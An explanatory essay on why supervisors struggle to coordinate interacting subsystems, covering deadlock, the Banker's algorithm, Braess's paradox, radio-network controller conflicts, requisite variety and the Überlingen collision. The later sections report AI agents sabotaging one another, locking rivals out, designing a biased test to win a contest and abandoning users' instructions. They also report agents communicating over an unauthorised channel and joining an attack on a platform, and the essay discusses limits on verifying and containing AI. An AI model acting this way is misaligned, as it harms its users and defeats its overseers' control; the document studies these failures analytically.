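Subsystems can obstruct one another without exchanging messages if they draw on the same limited supply. When a subsystem on the rover holds some power slots but needs more, keeping those slots while it waits is a sensible strategy. But if all three subsystems do this when no slots are free, they all wait forever.

### Deadlock

In a deadlock, every member of a group waits for something that only another member can release. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra called this the "deadly embrace" in *Cooperating sequential processes*, and his example shows that the risk begins well before the resource runs out. Two programs share 100 pages of computer memory. One holds 40 pages and may need a total of 80, while the other holds 20 and may need a total of 60. Each may request 40 more, and 40 are free, so either program could finish and release its pages.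 If each takes one more page, each may still need 39 but only 38 are free, so neither can be sure of finishing.

Dijkstra rejected any solution that might require stopping a program halfway and throwing away its work. The rover's supervisor works under the same constraint. A subsystem keeps its slots until its task ends, so the supervisor cannot break a deadlock by taking slots back and has to prevent deadlocks instead.

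One way to prevent deadlock is to start tasks only while their combined maximum demands do not exceed the supply. Dijkstra considered this safe but unnecessarily restrictive, since it reserves each task's maximum for its entire run.

### The Banker's algorithm

Dijkstra's alternative treats the supervisor as a banker with a fixed amount of capital. Each customer states in advance the most it will need to borrow. Once a customer has what it asks for, it finishes its business in a finite time and repays everything. The banker may make a customer wait, but must eventually lend any amount up to the stated maximum.

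Dijkstra (1982), in *The mathematics behind the Banker's Algorithm*, calls a pattern of loans and needs safe if the banker has some strategy that guarantees every present and future request within a finite time. The test for safety uses two quantities:

claim = need − loan

cash = capital − sum of all loans

A customer's claim is the most it may still borrow before repaying anything. When a customer makes a request, the algorithm works as follows:

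1. Suppose that the banker grants the request, and update the customer's loan and claim and the banker's cash.
2. Look for a customer whose claim is no larger than the cash.
3. Suppose that this customer borrows its full claim, finishes and repays everything. The cash is then larger than before by the amount of the customer's loan.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the remaining customers until all have finished or no remaining claim fits within the cash.
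5. If all the customers have finished, grant the request. Otherwise, make the customer wait.

The search never has to go back and try a different order. The cash only grows as customers finish, so a customer that could finish early in the search can also finish later. Dijkstra proves that one failed attempt is enough to show a pattern is unsafe.

In Ramadge and Wonham's terms, requests are uncontrollable events and grants are events the supervisor can disable. The algorithm disables a grant only when no strategy could then guarantee that every subsystem finishes. It is therefore as permissive as a supervisor can be while keeping that guarantee.

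### The rover's ten slots

Suppose that the rover's subsystems hold eight of the ten slots, which leaves two free:

| | Holds | Maximum claim | May still request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Instrument | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Heater | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The heater may request only one more slot, so it can finish. It then returns its slots, leaving four free. That is enough for driving to finish, which leaves eight free. The instrument can then finish too, so the state is safe. The simpler rule of adding up maximum demands would not have allowed this state, because the maximums total 17. Under that rule, driving and the heater could not run together, even with the instrument off.

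Now the instrument requests both free slots. If the supervisor grants them, the instrument holds four slots and may still request two, driving may request four, and the heater one. No slots are free, so none of the three is guaranteed to finish, and the state is unsafe. The supervisor can safely grant one slot, because the heater could use the other and finish. That would leave three free, the most the instrument could still request.

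With luck, a system in an unsafe state can still avoid deadlock. NYU's course notes *Operating Systems* (2008) point out that tasks may finish without ever requesting their maximum. If the instrument completes its measurement with four slots, it returns all four and the danger of deadlock passes.

The test also depends on the stated maximums being correct. Suppose the heater's true maximum is five, but the supervisor's records still list three. In the original state, only two slots are free, but the heater may request three more, and driving and the instrument may each request four more. No subsystem can be sure of finishing, so the state the supervisor judged safe was unsafe even before it granted any further requests.

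This error can occur even when the heater's requests are accurate. The supervisor's record was correct when the heater's element was new, but the heater requests more slots as the element wears. Once each slot adds only three degrees, it requests five slots on an evening when it used to request three. A subsystem may also misstate its maximum to get more slots, which is an incentive problem.

Dijkstra's other conditions can also fail. If the cold battery can supply only nine slots, one is free instead of two. The heater can still finish, but only three slots will then be free, and driving and the instrument may each need four more.

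The Banker's algorithm assumes that every task ends in a finite time and returns its slots, which is hard to guarantee when subsystems have their own objectives. The instrument selects the actions that complete the most measurements, and it loses its slots when its task ends. If it can add another measurement to the same task, it may score higher by never finishing, and the algorithm would still treat its slots as returnable. Fixed quotas would prevent one subsystem from using up the others' slots, though they would leave some idle.

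### Preventing a circular wait

Some systems can avoid deadlock without a supervisor that tracks claims. In Dijkstra's dining philosophers problem, philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up their left forks at the same time, every fork is taken and nobody can eat. This deadlock cannot occur if the forks are numbered and everyone picks up the lower-numbered one first, or if one philosopher picks up the right fork first while the others start with the left.

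*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) gave this problem to groups of five AI agents that acted simultaneously. Without messages between the agents, the deadlock rate ranged from 25% with GPT-5.2 to 90% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agents that chose actions at random deadlocked in only 13% of runs, although the samples were too small to distinguish this rate reliably from GPT-5.2's.

The same Gemini model had no deadlocks in 20 runs when the prompt told even-numbered agents to start with the right fork and odd-numbered agents with the left. Three rounds of messages before each action also eliminated deadlock in 20 runs. A single round left the deadlock rate at 87%, perhaps because the agents had no chance to revise their plans after reading one another's.

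These figures probably overstate permanent deadlock. Hasan and BusiReddyGari counted a run as deadlocked if it reached the time limit, or as soon as every fork was in use and no agent had two, even though the agents could still have put their forks down. Still, the differences between conditions suggest that a fixed rule can do more to prevent deadlock than a general instruction to reach the goal.

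Copies of one model may be especially prone to competing claims because they tend to make the same choice at the same time. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 18 of 30 agents that started work together gave their separate versions of a program the same name.

An ordering rule works when the resources are distinct. If the rover's tasks each needed its camera and its radio, requiring them to request the camera first would prevent one task from holding the camera while another holds the radio and each waits for what the other has. The ten power slots are interchangeable, so the supervisor still needs to know how many each task may require.

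### Adding capacity can slow everyone down

Deadlock stops a system, but sensible choices about a shared resource can also slow it down while every part keeps working. In Braess's paradox, a new road makes every driver's journey longer.

In the usual example, 4,000 drivers travel from a start to an end through either A or B. The road from the start to A takes T/100 minutes when T drivers use it, and the road from A to the end always takes 45 minutes. On the other route, the road from the start to B always takes 45 minutes, and the road from B to the end takes T/100 minutes. The drivers settle into two groups of 2,000, one on each route, and everyone's journey takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

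The road authority then opens a link from A to B that takes no time to cross. A T/100 road takes at most 40 minutes, even with all 4,000 drivers on it, so it is always faster than a 45-minute road. Every driver now goes from the start to A, over the link to B, and on to the end. The journey takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. A single driver who went back to either old route would take 85 minutes.

This outcome is an equilibrium, meaning that no driver can do better by changing route alone. The price of anarchy measures how much such outcomes cost a group:

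price of anarchy = total cost in the worst equilibrium ÷ lowest possible total cost

Before the link opens, the price of anarchy is 1, because no division of the traffic can beat an average of 65 minutes. After it opens, the best arrangement sends 500 drivers over the link and 1,750 along each of the old routes, which gives an average of about 64.7 minutes. The price of anarchy is then 80 ÷ 64.7, or about 1.24. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved that this ratio never exceeds 4/3 when each road's travel time is a constant plus an amount proportional to its traffic.

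The link is therefore worth having only if someone can limit its use, and even then it saves only about 20 seconds per driver on average. The best arrangement is also hard to maintain, because the 500 drivers who use the link take 45 minutes and the others take 67.5, so everyone on the old routes would like to switch.

The paradox shows a limit on what a supervisor can learn from a calculation that treats demand as fixed. An eleventh power slot on the rover could never make a safe state unsafe, because the Banker's algorithm treats the subsystems' claims as fixed. But the road authority's link does harm because drivers change their routes once it opens.

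A low price of anarchy might not satisfy the supervisor either, because the ratio reflects only the subsystems' own objectives, and none of the rover's subsystems has an objective that involves the ridge.

Anthropic observed a much larger loss when AI agents managed jobs on a system with limited capacity and had no other means of coordinating. The agents wrote programs that checked for an opening 30 times a second. An agent benefits from checking more often only while the others check less. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

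### Controllers with competing targets

Engineered controllers also compete for resources, though some apparent competition is a conflict between the goals of a single controller. In one experiment in *Intelligent Management of Mobile Systems through Computational Self-Awareness*, a four-core mobile processor encoded video with targets of 60 frames per second and 5 watts. It could reach either target alone but not both. A single controller, built in two versions, pursued both targets with weights that its designers had fixed in advance. One version accepted a 30% error in power to avoid a 1% error in frame rate, and the other had the opposite priorities. Neither could adapt when the relative importance of the targets changed.

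No supervisor could have made both targets achievable on that processor, but one could decide which target mattered more at a given moment. The study tested this on a chip with two groups of cores, each with its own controller. The supervisor chose between two stored sets of priorities, one favouring performance and the other favouring power. The study compared this approach with alternatives that included pairs of uncoordinated controllers, which either always favoured performance or always favoured power.

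When the load was light, the power-first pair used the whole power budget and produced more frames than necessary, because its main objective was to match the power target. The supervised controllers used 25% less power. Later, background tasks made the target frame rate unattainable within the chip's power limit. The performance-first pair came within about 5% of the target but exceeded the power limit by more than 30%. The supervisor switched priorities, stayed within the limit, and achieved a higher frame rate than the power-first pair. It could do this only because it could change its subsystems' objectives.

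Data centres can have a similar conflict when one program manages power and another manages performance. Suppose ten servers draw 300 watts each, and the power manager has to bring the total below 2,700 watts. It slows the processors until each server draws 260 watts, for a total of 2,600. Requests now take longer, so the performance manager turns on two more servers, which raises the total to 3,120 watts, above the original 3,000. If the power manager slows the processors again, the performance manager may add more servers. Each program's response is reasonable on its own, and the conflict would be hard to see in either program's records.

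### Independently written radio applications

Mobile networks have the added difficulty that the controllers may come from different companies. Open RAN, a set of open standards for radio networks, lets an operator run control applications from several suppliers on the same network. *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) describes a direct conflict as one in which applications try to set the same parameter to different values. Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2026), in *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN*, study an example in which one application adjusts transmit power to improve coverage and another adjusts it to save energy.

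In an indirect conflict, the applications set different parameters that affect the same performance measure. An implicit conflict comes from a less obvious dependency, which may appear only when the network is running. A supervisor can detect a direct conflict by comparing commands, but it can predict the other two only with a model of how the parameters interact. *Towards xApp Conflict Evaluation with Explainable Machine Learning and Causal Inference* (2025) reported that no standard mechanism existed for detecting or resolving any of these conflicts.

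In *Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN*, Sinha, Dzaferagic and colleagues (2026) produced conflicts on real radio equipment with five phones. They divided the phones into three groups, each with a share of the radio capacity. One application moved capacity between the groups according to demand. Another guaranteed one phone in each group 40% of the total.

Over about 17 minutes, Sinha and colleagues' detector logged 147 episodes in which a phone's guarantee exceeded its group's share, and 49 in which the guarantees together exceeded the total capacity. These counts are weak evidence of how often such conflicts would occur in practice, because they created the excess on purpose. The three guarantees added up to 120%, and no group could receive more than 39%, so both conflicts were certain from the start. The counts also exclude repeats within 20 seconds.

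The experiment is more useful for showing where the conflict came from. The first application could never allocate more than 100% of the capacity, so testing it alone would not have revealed the problem. The equipment also treated a group's configured share as a weighting, not a ceiling, and measured use exceeded that share 39% of the time in the first 150 control cycles. A supervisor that checked only the commands would have been wrong about who was using the capacity.

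Once a supervisor finds a conflict, it must decide whether to intervene. *Cost-Aware Conflict Triage for xApp Control Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026), by Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, tests a selective policy in simulations with four applications. The supervisor postponed action in 66.8% of conflicts, intervened in 19.8% and tolerated the remaining 13.4%. Its average net benefit per intervention was 3.9 times that of a supervisor that always intervened. But this average rises whenever a supervisor skips its least useful interventions, so the higher figure doesn't show that the network performed better overall.

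### Coding agents with incompatible instructions

Coding agents can obstruct one another even when they have the same goal. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* describes a Stanford study of more than 650 software tasks in which the best agents lost nearly half their capability when they worked in pairs.

Anthropic asked groups of agents to build a computer game in a shared code repository. Agents running on two earlier models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, made many conflicting changes and often abandoned them. Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview mostly avoided this by each working in their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files substantially and still had a high rate of accepted changes. In some runs, Anthropic used the prompt to appoint one agent as chief executive and tell the others to take assignments from it, but the games were no better.

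Anthropic also studied agents that could not all carry out their instructions. Three copies of the same model each had to convert a program on a shared machine into a different programming language. At first, none was told about the others. The researchers observed each run for four hours and did 120 runs per model.

Agents on all the tested models soon assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing them and began sabotaging one another's work. They disabled accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised harmful code as another agent's. Some runs ended when one agent locked the others out or when all but one gave up. Others ended in a truce, in which the agents agreed to stand down or settle the matter another way.

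The outcome depended heavily on the model. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Agents sometimes behaved badly before reaching a truce. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked the others out and later restored their access.

In many of the successful runs, the agents removed their harmful code, explained the conflict, and asked a human to intervene. This was sensible because the fault was in the instructions. No single version of the program could satisfy all three, and the agents had no authority to decide which user should give way.

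Some Mythos 5 agents settled the question by holding a performance contest between the languages. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losing agents accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions, so the agents gained horizontal alignment with one another but lost vertical alignment with two of the three users. A supervisor that checked only whether the conflict had stopped would have counted this as a success.

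These results may not carry over directly to mixed groups of agents, since every run used three copies of one model, and Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more in their behavior. The lockouts also depended on the agents' access. One Mythos Preview agent noted that its administrator rights would let it revoke the others' access. If only the supervisor had those rights, it could prevent the lockouts, but it would still need a person to choose the language.

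## Why a supervisor may not know enough to direct the parts

Someone who has to pick one programming language for three users would want to know why each of them asked for a different one. The users know, but the supervisor may see only three conflicting instructions. A general argument suggests that some supervisors can never close this kind of gap:

1. To direct its subsystems, a supervisor must tell apart all the situations that need different commands.
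2. The knowledge that separates these situations lies in the subsystems.
3. Reports to the supervisor compress this knowledge.
4. The subsystems react to commands, so the supervisor's knowledge of them can go out of date as soon as it acts.
5. Therefore, there are systems that no supervisor can direct in detail.

The conclusion applies only to some systems, and only when the supervisor directs the subsystems in detail. It may not apply to a supervisor that sets limits or a broad goal and leaves the rest to the subsystems.

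### Situations, commands and outcomes

Almost by definition, a supervisor must be able to tell apart situations that need different commands. If two such situations look the same to the supervisor, it will give the wrong command in at least one of them. It is less obvious how many situations a supervisor has to distinguish.

W. Ross Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) gives the example of a butler who expects one of three guests. Mr A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs B only gin or brandy, and Mr C only red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar holds whisky, gin and sherry. To satisfy whichever guest comes, the butler only needs to know whether it is Mrs B, who gets gin, or one of the two men, who both get sherry.

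Ashby also worked out how bad the outcomes can be in less forgiving situations. He treats regulation as a game played on a table, in which each row is a disturbance and each column is a move the regulator can make. The regulator sees which disturbance has occurred and picks a column, and the cell where the row and column meet gives the outcome. Ashby assumes that no outcome appears twice in the same column.

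Suppose each of the rover's three subsystems can be in any of eight modes, so the rover has 8³ = 512 joint states. Picture a table of outcomes with a row for each state and a column for each of the supervisor's sixteen commands. Each outcome appears at most once in a column, so at most sixteen states can lead to it. The 512 states therefore lead to at least 512 ÷ 16 = 32 distinguishable outcomes, however well the supervisor chooses its commands.

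This is the law of requisite variety. If V stands for the logarithm of the number of possibilities, the law becomes a subtraction:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(commands)

In bits, which are logarithms to base 2, the rover has 9 − 4 = 5, and 2⁵ is again 32.

The supervisor in this game sees every row, so it lacks commands, not knowledge. The same arithmetic applies to a lack of knowledge. Suppose the supervisor has 512 commands but receives a report that sorts the joint states into only sixteen classes. It has to give the same command for every state in a class, and at least one class contains 32 or more states. As *The Law of Requisite Variety* explains, a regulator that reacts in the same way to two different disturbances gets two different results.

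This minimum depends on the assumption that no outcome repeats within a column. Ashby makes the assumption to exclude games that are too easy to be interesting, but many real systems are easy in this way. A tortoise's shell, for example, reduces many different blows to the same negligible disturbance inside. If an outcome can appear up to k times in a column, the minimum falls to 512 ÷ (16k), or one outcome when k is 32.

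Subsystems can provide some of this protection. If the heater kept its own eight modes from affecting the outcome, the supervisor would face 64 situations instead of 512, and the minimum would fall from 32 outcomes to four. Ashby stresses that no new device can overturn the law, because it is a fact about tables, but a designer who can build better subsystems can change the table.

### What a bit of observation is worth

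Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, put a similar limit on what a controller can gain from observing a system. They measure uncertainty by entropy, H, which is n bits for a system with 2ⁿ equally likely states. Their bound is

ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X; C)

The left-hand side is the reduction in uncertainty when the controller observes the system before acting. The first term on the right is the largest reduction it could achieve without observing. The second is the mutual information, which is the information the controller C obtains about the state X. Each bit of this information can therefore remove at most one extra bit of uncertainty.

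Suppose a hatch on the rover is equally likely to be open or shut, and the supervisor's only button reverses its position. If the supervisor presses the button without looking, the odds don't change. A perfect sensor supplies one bit of information, so the supervisor can make sure the hatch is shut. A sensor that is wrong one time in ten supplies about 0.53 bits, and the hatch ends up shut 90% of the time.

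If the button always closed the hatch instead, the supervisor could remove the whole bit of uncertainty without a sensor, because the hatch would end up closed whether it had been open or closed before. Similarly, the supervisor can switch off the rover's wheels and instrument without knowing what they were doing, although this also ends any useful work they had under way.

In Touchette and Lloyd's longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, the bound's open-loop term is the largest reduction from any starting distribution, not just the actual one. Other distributions matter because an observation narrows the possibilities, and a command may work better on the narrower set than on the original one. The bound also applies only to a single action, as *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) points out, so a supervisor that acts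 repeatedly can gather more information along the way.

If the rover's 512 joint states are equally likely, identifying the current one takes nine bits of information, and a report with sixteen possible values supplies at most four. If the commands only rearrange the states and never merge them, at least five bits of uncertainty remain after one action, as in Ashby's calculation.

Low uncertainty is not the same as success, since a rover that has frozen solid is in a very predictable state. Touchette and Lloyd regard the ability to limit entropy as a prerequisite for control, but a supervisor may not need even that. If all the remaining states count as success, it doesn't matter which of them occurs.

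### Whether a good regulator needs a model

A stronger claim is that a supervisor must contain a model of whatever it supervises. This claim goes back to Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), whose title overstates the theorem.

The theorem concerns regulators that make the outcome as predictable as possible and are no more complicated than they need to be. Such a regulator always responds to the same system state with the same action. Conant and Ashby call this mapping from states to actions a model, and it may assign the same action to many states. Wentworth explains in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that the regulator is equivalent to one that first reconstructs the system's variables and then chooses its action from them, though it need not reconstruct anything internally.

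The original theorem also assumes that the regulator knows the system's state perfectly, according to *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026). The theorem therefore does not address a supervisor that knows too little.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, note that artificial life research has produced many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. They prove a different theorem, which says that if an agent succeeds at a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them. These beliefs may amount to only a trivial model, which is how they explain the systems that seem to have none.

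The overstated version still appears in work such as *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), which takes the theorem to establish that any effective regulator must contain a model. On the weaker reading, the theorem adds little to the argument about supervisors. The supervisor of the cat and the mouse kept the animals apart with only two states, which model the maze only in a very limited sense.

### Knowledge that stays in the parts

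The best-known argument that the relevant knowledge lies in the parts comes from economics. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Friedrich Hayek argued that a central planner cannot collect the knowledge an economy depends on, because much of it concerns particular circumstances at a particular time and place. One of his examples is a shipper who earns a living by finding cargo for ships that would otherwise sail half empty. A ship might leave before a planner heard about the empty space. Statistics omit this kind of knowledge because they add together items that differ in location or quality, and a decision may depend on those differences.

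Hayek concluded that the person on the spot should usually decide. He recognised that this person also needs some information about the rest of the economy, and thought prices could supply it. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and its users can economise without knowing why it rose.

*Hierarchical Self-awareness and Authority for Scalable Self-integrating Systems* (Diaconescu, Porter and colleagues, 2018) describes gaps in knowledge at every level of a hierarchy of controllers. The lower levels have detailed knowledge of a narrow area, while the higher levels have broad knowledge without the details. A higher level can therefore coordinate the parts, but it cannot guarantee that its decision is good for any one of them, or even workable.

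So the claim that the separating knowledge lies in the subsystems is only partly right. When the instrument requested the rover's last two free slots, it had data on how much power its measurement needed. But whether the supervisor could safely grant both slots depended on all three subsystems' claims, and none of them had data on the others' claims. Similarly, in the US government's cheese campaigns, neither agency's brief showed the conflict. In such cases the supervisor has to query several subsystems and combine their answers, which it is better placed to do than any of them.

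### What a summary leaves out

Diaconescu and colleagues treat discarding detail as the purpose of a hierarchy. No single controller could process everything in a large system fast enough, so each level passes up a summary. This causes trouble only when two situations need different commands but produce the same summary.

A supervisor may lack information it needs even when the reports it receives are accurate. On a cold evening, the rover's heater takes three slots to bring the electronics to 5 °C with a new element and five with a badly worn one. A supervisor that receives only the temperature cannot distinguish the two cases, although one heater has ample spare capacity and the other may fail on the next cold night.

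Ashby noticed that a good regulator stops disturbances from affecting the quantity it protects, which makes that quantity a poor source of information about the disturbances. He suggests choosing between two water baths by testing both for a day and comparing their temperature records. The better bath is the one whose record contains no sign of the heat and cold that reached it. Similarly, the better the rover's heater works, the less a supervisor can learn from its temperature readings about the weather or the heating element.

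Chin and colleagues list other ways sensing can fail, including bias, measurements that are too coarse, and indicators that lag behind events. The heater's reading is accurate, precise enough, and prompt, but it measures the wrong thing for the decision about tomorrow night.

A short summary can also be adequate. The Banker's algorithm needs only each subsystem's current holding and maximum claim. Dijkstra could keep the summary short because he knew which decision it had to support. It is harder to support a decision that nobody foresaw when choosing what to report. A designer who never thought about wear, for example, would have no reason to include how many degrees each slot adds.

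### Subsystems that respond to commands

In Ashby's game the regulator moves last, which is a large advantage. A supervisor often has to move first, and a subsystem then chooses what to do about the command. One of Ashby's tables shows how much the order can matter:

| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | b | a | c |
| Row 2 | a | c | b |
| Row 3 | c | b | a |

Suppose the supervisor wants outcome a. It can always get a if it sees the subsystem's row before choosing a column. If it has to announce the column first, a subsystem that wants to avoid a can always do so, because a appears only once in each column. In both games, the supervisor has the same commands and knows the whole table.

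Most subsystems do not try to defeat their supervisor, which makes them easier to direct. If the subsystem picks row 2 whatever the command, the supervisor can announce α. If it instead picks row 3 after α, row 1 after β and row 2 after γ, because that suits its own objective, the supervisor should announce β. A reaction is harmful only to the extent that the supervisor cannot predict it, and predicting the response to a single command that works may be enough.

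Subsystems are harder to predict when they can find new uses for what the supervisor tells them. Diaconescu and colleagues mention markets, where people read price changes as clues to what others intend, and can cause bubbles and crashes by acting on them. They think signals work more reliably in technical systems whose agents cannot innovate beyond their design. The rover's driving subsystem may be near the boundary between agents that can innovate in this way and agents that cannot. Engineers might foresee that it would lengthen its drives, but not that it would use wheel cleaning to travel.

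### Reading the program instead

A supervisor that cannot learn enough by watching a subsystem might examine the subsystem's program to predict what it will do. Computability theory limits this approach. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program and every input, whether running the program will harm people.

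The proof builds on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop. For any program T, one can write a second program that runs T in isolation and then does something harmful if and only if T stops. An algorithm that could always detect harm could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Rice's theorem extends the result to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

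These theorems rule out a method that works for every program, but they do not make any particular program's behaviour unknowable. In Alfonseca and colleagues' Busy Beaver example, the record holder among machines with five working states ran for 47,176,870 steps before stopping. About 40 others seemed never to stop, but nobody had proved it. Although the general problem is undecidable, an online collaboration settled all the remaining five-state machines in 2024 and proved that the record could not be beaten.

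A supervisor can also refuse to run any program that it cannot verify. This would exclude some harmless programs, but no theorem rules it out. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers verify restricted classes of programs, for example in train scheduling. They reply that a superintelligence would use a programming language too powerful for such methods and would take the whole state of the world as its input. But a powerful language does not by itself prevent verification, because people can also write very simple programs in it. The argument is stronger for a subsystem that will run any program it comes across, because verifying that subsystem in effect means verifying all programs.

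*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) proves that no algorithm can determine in general whether a safety property will survive a system's next self-modification. An algorithm can check one fixed, finite system at one moment, though perhaps not in a practical amount of time. The paper also argues that adding a second AI as supervisor doesn't solve the problem, because any supervisor able to audit a general AI would itself be a general AI and need its own supervisor. That regress seems to depend on how much the supervisor has to audit. A supervisor that only has to stop the wheels and heater from running together can be far simpler than the software that plans the route.

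Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, concludes that nobody can fully control advanced AI. He chooses to consider the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, but accepts that engineers can fully verify a program that plays noughts and crosses. The rover's heater is much closer to that program than to a superintelligence. The rover's learned driving module lies between the two because it is finite and may stay fixed during the mission, but nobody can easily read it.

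### The Überlingen collision

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo plane were flying at the same altitude on crossing paths near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, the two aircraft's collision avoidance systems, which coordinate with each other, told the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed the onboard system, so both aircraft descended. They collided, killing all 71 people on board.

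The controller did not know what the onboard systems had instructed, and he repeated his order to descend. Those instructions changed which command was needed, but his screen looked much the same before and after them. The information that distinguished the two situations was in the two cockpits. His order also changed what the Tupolev's crew did, since they would probably have climbed without it. The collision therefore closely fits most of the argument.

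The collision gives less support to the conclusion. The controller lacked only perhaps one or two bits of information about which aircraft had an instruction to climb. A data link could have sent this to the ground, but it would have had to arrive at once, because less than a minute passed between the controller's first order and the collision. A clear rule that crews must follow the onboard system over the controller would have required no extra knowledge on the ground.

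The Boeing's crew reported by radio that they were descending on the onboard system's instruction, but the controller did not register the message. He lacked this knowledge partly because of how other people had organised his work. He was working alone at two workstations, and maintenance had disabled a visual conflict warning and the main telephone system. German accident investigators also blamed contradictory rules about the onboard system and the company's practice of leaving one controller on duty at night.

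### Agents that were not isolated

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing about 1,200 AI agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another, but they made contact through an unauthorised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. After a method of attacking the AI platform Hugging Face became known, more than 90% of the 533 agents then active joined the attack. This account comes from UA.News' *Anthropic study points to ethical risks of AI agent teams*, which relays a CNBC article and summarises an analysis by the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research.

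A large group of agents is much easier to supervise if the supervisor can assume that they don't communicate. Suppose that one agent in a hundred would find a harmful shortcut by itself. Among 1,200 isolated agents, about twelve would find it. If the agents can communicate, a single discovery might reach all 1,200. A supervisor could study a few agents closely, estimate the rate of discovery correctly, and still underestimate by a factor of a hundred how many agents would learn the shortcut.

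As the argument predicts, the agents knew something their supervisor needed to know. METR and Redwood Research could count the messages afterwards, so records existed, and the knowledge was not hidden in internal details too complex to report. The supervisor's model of the system seems not to have included a channel between the agents, so more detailed reports on each agent's progress would not necessarily have helped.

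### Knowing who the expert is

If missing knowledge is the obstacle, as the argument assumes, then a group that knows where to find the best answer should use that answer. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, using teams of four AI agents with no supervisor or assigned roles. The agents discussed a problem for four rounds and then voted.

Pappu and colleagues had a team of agents rank fifteen items by their usefulness after a crash on the Moon, then compared the ranking with NASA's. One agent received all the expert information. When the team wasn't told which agent this was, its error was on average 79% larger than the expert's would have been alone. When the prompt named the expert and urged the others to defer, the error was still 82% larger. The difference is well within the margin of error, so naming the expert and urging deference had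 no detectable effect.

The transcripts suggest why. In one, the expert explained that the crew would be on the light side of the Moon and that their spacesuits regulated temperature, so a portable heater should not move up the list. Another agent acknowledged these points but proposed moving the heater partway up as a compromise. Teams did worse when they compromised more and better when they deferred more. They also did worse relative to the expert as they grew from two agents to eight.

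The finding is less uniform than the paper's summary suggests. In a task where several agents each held part of the answer and the team knew who held what, the team's average error was 17% larger than the expert baseline, with a standard error of 18 percentage points, so there may have been no shortfall. On five standard AI benchmarks, teams of different models learned which member was the most expert on each question, and they beat the best single model on four of the five. On the hardest benchmark they scored 36%, against 29% for the best single model, but they could have scored 47.5% by always using a member with the right answer when there was one. The largest shortfall that Pappu and colleagues report, 41.1%, comes from teams that did not know who the expert was.

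The Moon task used small models that were already old by 2026, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, and it tested teams of equals rather than a supervisor with the power to decide. Even so, it shows that information can reach the place where a group makes its decision and still have too little influence on the result. The argument combines these two steps. The teams' reluctance to defer to an expert also made them hard to mislead when one member tried to sabotage them. A supervisor that always deferred to the named expert would lose that protection if someone named the wrong agent.

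### Asking for less, or finding out more

One way around the argument is to set a coarser goal. If the rover only has to survive the night, any state in which it survives will do, and for each situation the supervisor needs only one command that works. Sixteen commands can cover 512 situations if each works in a separate set of 32. The supervisor's task is even easier if one command, such as giving the heater priority over everything else, works in nearly all of them.

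A goal that is simple to state may still require detailed knowledge. If no command works in more than ten of the 512 situations, the supervisor needs at least 52 commands and enough information to choose among them, even though the only outcomes that matter are survival and failure. On a very cold night, for example, survival could depend on whether the heating element was worn. Commands that work across many situations help a supervisor, and a coarse goal makes such commands more likely but does not guarantee that they exist.

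A supervisor can also learn what it does not know by experiment. It could grant the heater exactly two slots for a while and watch the temperature. A new element would warm the electronics by ten degrees and the badly worn one by six, so a single trial would reveal wear that might not show up in months of ordinary temperature readings. The supervisor would not need to know why the element had weakened.

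Experiments take time, however, and the system has to stay much the same until they end. A trial that can only succeed or fail gives at most one bit of information, so identifying one of 512 equally likely states takes at least nine trials. The Zurich controller did not have time for even one trial. A subsystem may also adapt to the trials, as the driving subsystem adapted to the limit on drives, so that by the last trial it may no longer behave as it did in the first.

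Designers can reduce the need for experiments by building subsystems that are easy to inspect. They could make the heater report how many degrees each slot adds, or keep the route planner simple enough to verify. For a rover whose parts all come from one team, this is probably the best answer to the argument that a supervisor may not know enough to direct the parts, since the designers could have made the parts send most of the information it lacks.

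This approach works less well for a large system with parts from many sources. Each extra report takes up some of the supervisor's attention, and the Boeing crew's radio message shows that a fact can be sent without anyone taking it in. A supervisor that inspects parts one at a time may also miss an unplanned channel between them. A subsystem may even have a reason to mislead a supervisor that depends on its reports. For example, an instrument that gets more power by overstating its needs can complete a detailed report that still leaves the supervisor worse informed than before.

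## Steering through rewards, prices and payments

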